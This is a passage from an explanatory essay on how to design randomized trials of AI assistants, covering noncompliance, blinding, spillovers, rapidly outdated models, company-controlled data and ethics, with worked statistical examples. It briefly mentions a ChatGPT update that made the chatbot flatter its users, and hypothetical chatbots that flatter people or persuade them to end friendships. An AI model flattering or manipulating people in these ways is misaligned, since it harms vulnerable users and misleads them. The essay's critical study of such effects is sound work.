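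Researchers can supervise the sessions or block AI on participants' devices, as in a deactivation experiment. If they can only record who used AI, they can divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use, here 50 percentage points. The result describes people whose use depended on which group they were assigned to. It excludes the 40 percent who would have used AI regardless, and for a popular assistant these may be its most devoted users.

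Encouraging a random half of people to use an assistant has the same limitation. When most people already use AI, few will start because they were encouraged.

### Everyone knows who has an assistant

In a drug trial, both groups can take pills that look identical, so they expect the same benefit. AI assistants have no convincing placebo. Researchers could give the comparison group a very weak chatbot, but many people would notice, and the trial would then compare two chatbots instead of comparing an assistant with no assistant.

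Participants who know which group they are in may give the answers they think researchers want. Those who joined hoping for an assistant and didn't get one may also try less hard, as some of METR's developers apparently did on tasks without AI. Their lower effort makes the assistant look better than it is.

Researchers can at least keep graders and investigators from knowing who had AI. The lawyers who graded the patent drafts didn't know which ones came from colleagues who had it, and the investigators in the biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), didn't know which group participants were in. Researchers can also tell some participants what result is expected, as in the Mexican app trial, to test whether people adjust their answers to please. None of these methods removes participants' own expectations, which are hardest to separate from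 the assistant's effect when the outcome is a feeling, such as loneliness.

### Effects on other people

A trial can correctly find that people with an assistant did better than people without one, yet mislead about what would happen if everyone had it. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a random 50 of them get an assistant that improves their applications. Seven of these 50 get a job, compared with three of the others, so access appears to raise the chance of a job from 6 to 14 percent. But with only 10 jobs available, 10 percent of applicants would get one whether all of them had the assistant or none did. Without the assistant, each group would have got about five jobs, so the first group's two extra jobs would otherwise have gone to the comparison group.

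The remedy is to compare whole groups, such as towns, schools or firms, so that people who affect each other are on the same side of the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this for software, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple coding assistants and AI agents made people writing code more productive, but the firms' output of finished software rose less. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

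Firms chose when to adopt, so Chen and Stratton had to assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Comparing firms also misses the effects that one firm's adoption has on another. If early adopters took customers from late ones, the late adopters' losses would make the early adopters' gains look larger.

Randomly assigning whole groups solves the problem of firms choosing for themselves, but it is expensive because people in a group resemble each other. The researchers in Maryland assigned 30 instructors with an average of 79 students each. If the grades of two students with the same instructor correlate at only 0.05, the effective number of students falls from 2,379 to

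2,379 ÷ (1 + 78 × 0.05) ≈ 485

To measure spillovers directly, researchers can also vary the share of people with access. They might give an assistant to nobody in some towns, half the applicants in others and all of them in the rest. They can then compare applicants without the assistant in the half-access towns with applicants in the towns where nobody has it. If the first group does worse, the assistant is harming people who don't use it.

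An assistant can affect people who aren't in any of the trial's groups. If it persuades a participant to end a friendship, a survey of participants will miss the effect on the friend. Researchers could ask participants to nominate friends or relatives to survey, but participants are unlikely to nominate someone they have just fallen out with.

### Results about last year's models

During the eight weeks of the biology trial, companies launched four leading AI models. Analysis and publication take even longer. The study of customer service agents at a software company, published in 2025, used data from 2020 and 2021.

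Models can also change in the middle of a trial, so people who join in March may test a different product from people who join in May. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the version fixed. This makes clear what the trial tested, but the product goes out of date sooner, and by the end of a long trial it may no longer be available.

Repeating trials is a better answer. Righetti proposes running large ones about every six months, or recruiting new participants continuously and giving them each new model as it appears. Most of the cost of the biology trial was fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly cheap. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests timing engineers with AI on about 50 standard tasks, at roughly $10,000 per model. This saves money by estimating how long the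 tasks would take without AI instead of measuring it, but any error in that estimate makes the result less accurate.

Researchers can also shorten the wait with early indicators, which are outcomes that usually predict later ones, but these predictions can be wrong. If each extra point on practice problems typically goes with half a point more on the exam, a trial could measure practice scores after two weeks and predict exam scores from them. In the earlier invented example, students with an assistant scored 20 points higher in practice, which would predict a 10-point gain on the exam, but they scored 5 points lower. Practice scores normally predict exam scores because both reflect what a student knows, but the assistant raised practice scores without adding knowledge.

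An early indicator works only if the assistant affects the later outcome through the indicator. Scores on a short test without AI would meet this requirement better than performance during assisted practice. Checking the requirement takes at least one trial long enough to observe the later outcome, and the result may not hold for the next model.

A long holdout, in which a company withholds a feature from the same users for two years, can show whether the feature's benefits fade or its harms accumulate. The company will have changed the feature many times by then, so the holdout measures the combined effect of all its versions. That may be closer to what users experience than the effect of any single version.

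### Trials that only developers can run

Only the company behind an assistant can turn it off for 100,000 people or see what all its users do. Outsiders can pay people to stop using it, at the prices above, or study what the company chooses to share.

The data companies share often has no comparison group. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), researchers working for OpenAI analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists, which let them describe in detail what scientists use AI for. They also surveyed scientists, 98 percent of whom expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Neither the messages nor the survey shows how much research the same scientists would have done without ChatGPT.

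Outside evaluators sometimes get access on conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that material was missing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the evidence, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

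If a company publicly registered a trial's design and main outcomes before starting, it could keep its trade secrets but couldn't quietly drop a trial that went badly. Data can also come from a third party. Chen and Stratton got theirs from Jellyfish, a firm that sells tools for analyzing engineering work and reviewed the manuscript only to protect confidential information. No comparable firm records whether people who ask ChatGPT about their marriage are happier a year later.

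A company's holdout experiment, even if published, would not settle whether users are better off with an assistant than without one. Someone who loses ChatGPT can open Gemini, so a single company can withhold a feature much more easily than it can leave people without any assistant. The company would also have to ask users about their lives, because its logs only record what they do in the app.

### Withholding help and exposing people to harm

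A no-assistant comparison requires some people to go without something that might help them. The usual justification is that nobody knows yet whether it helps. If experts disagree about whether an app relieves depression, people in the comparison group aren't giving up a known benefit, and they are spared a possible harm. This argument gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Once several good trials show that an app helps people in distress, researchers should compare new apps with that one instead of with nothing.

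Scarcity can also justify withholding an AI assistant from some people. If a clinic can afford one for only half of its patients this year, choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. A staggered rollout, in which chance decides who gets the assistant first, eventually gives everyone access. But the comparison group then disappears, so the trial can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

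Taking an assistant away from people who depend on it, such as some people with dyslexia, is harder to justify. Researchers can limit a trial to volunteers and let them leave at any time, and a university ethics board approved Zhao and colleagues' experiment. But protecting people who depend on an assistant keeps them out of the trial.

Trials can also leave out people at risk of harm. Excluding anyone with a history of delusions from a trial of a flattering chatbot makes the trial safer for its participants, but the trial then can't show how the chatbot affects people with that history. Deactivation experiments that include at-risk people are easier to defend because they reduce exposure to a product people already use.

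Rare harms are the hardest to measure in a trial. Suppose a serious crisis happens to 1 person in 1,000 without an assistant and to 2 in 1,000 with it. To detect the difference with 80 percent power, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, and about 23 people would suffer a crisis because they were given the assistant. Researchers can check the data during the trial and stop early if harm appears, but they need a stricter significance threshold for each check. With five checks at the usual threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 percent.

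Skipping the trial does not protect people if the company then releases the assistant untested. With 100 million users, the same risk would cause 100,000 extra crises, and without a comparison group nobody could tell them from the 100,000 that would have happened anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, without asking them to agree to a test. A trial exposes far fewer people, and researchers tell them about the risk and can stop the trial.

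That argument supports trials before a wide release. It doesn't justify exposing people to a harm researchers are already confident about, or skipping consent. Companies routinely test versions on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. This may be acceptable for the color of a button, but a company that randomly assigns people a more flattering confidant, or takes away one they talk to every night, should ask them first. Asking will make the sample less typical, because some people will say no.
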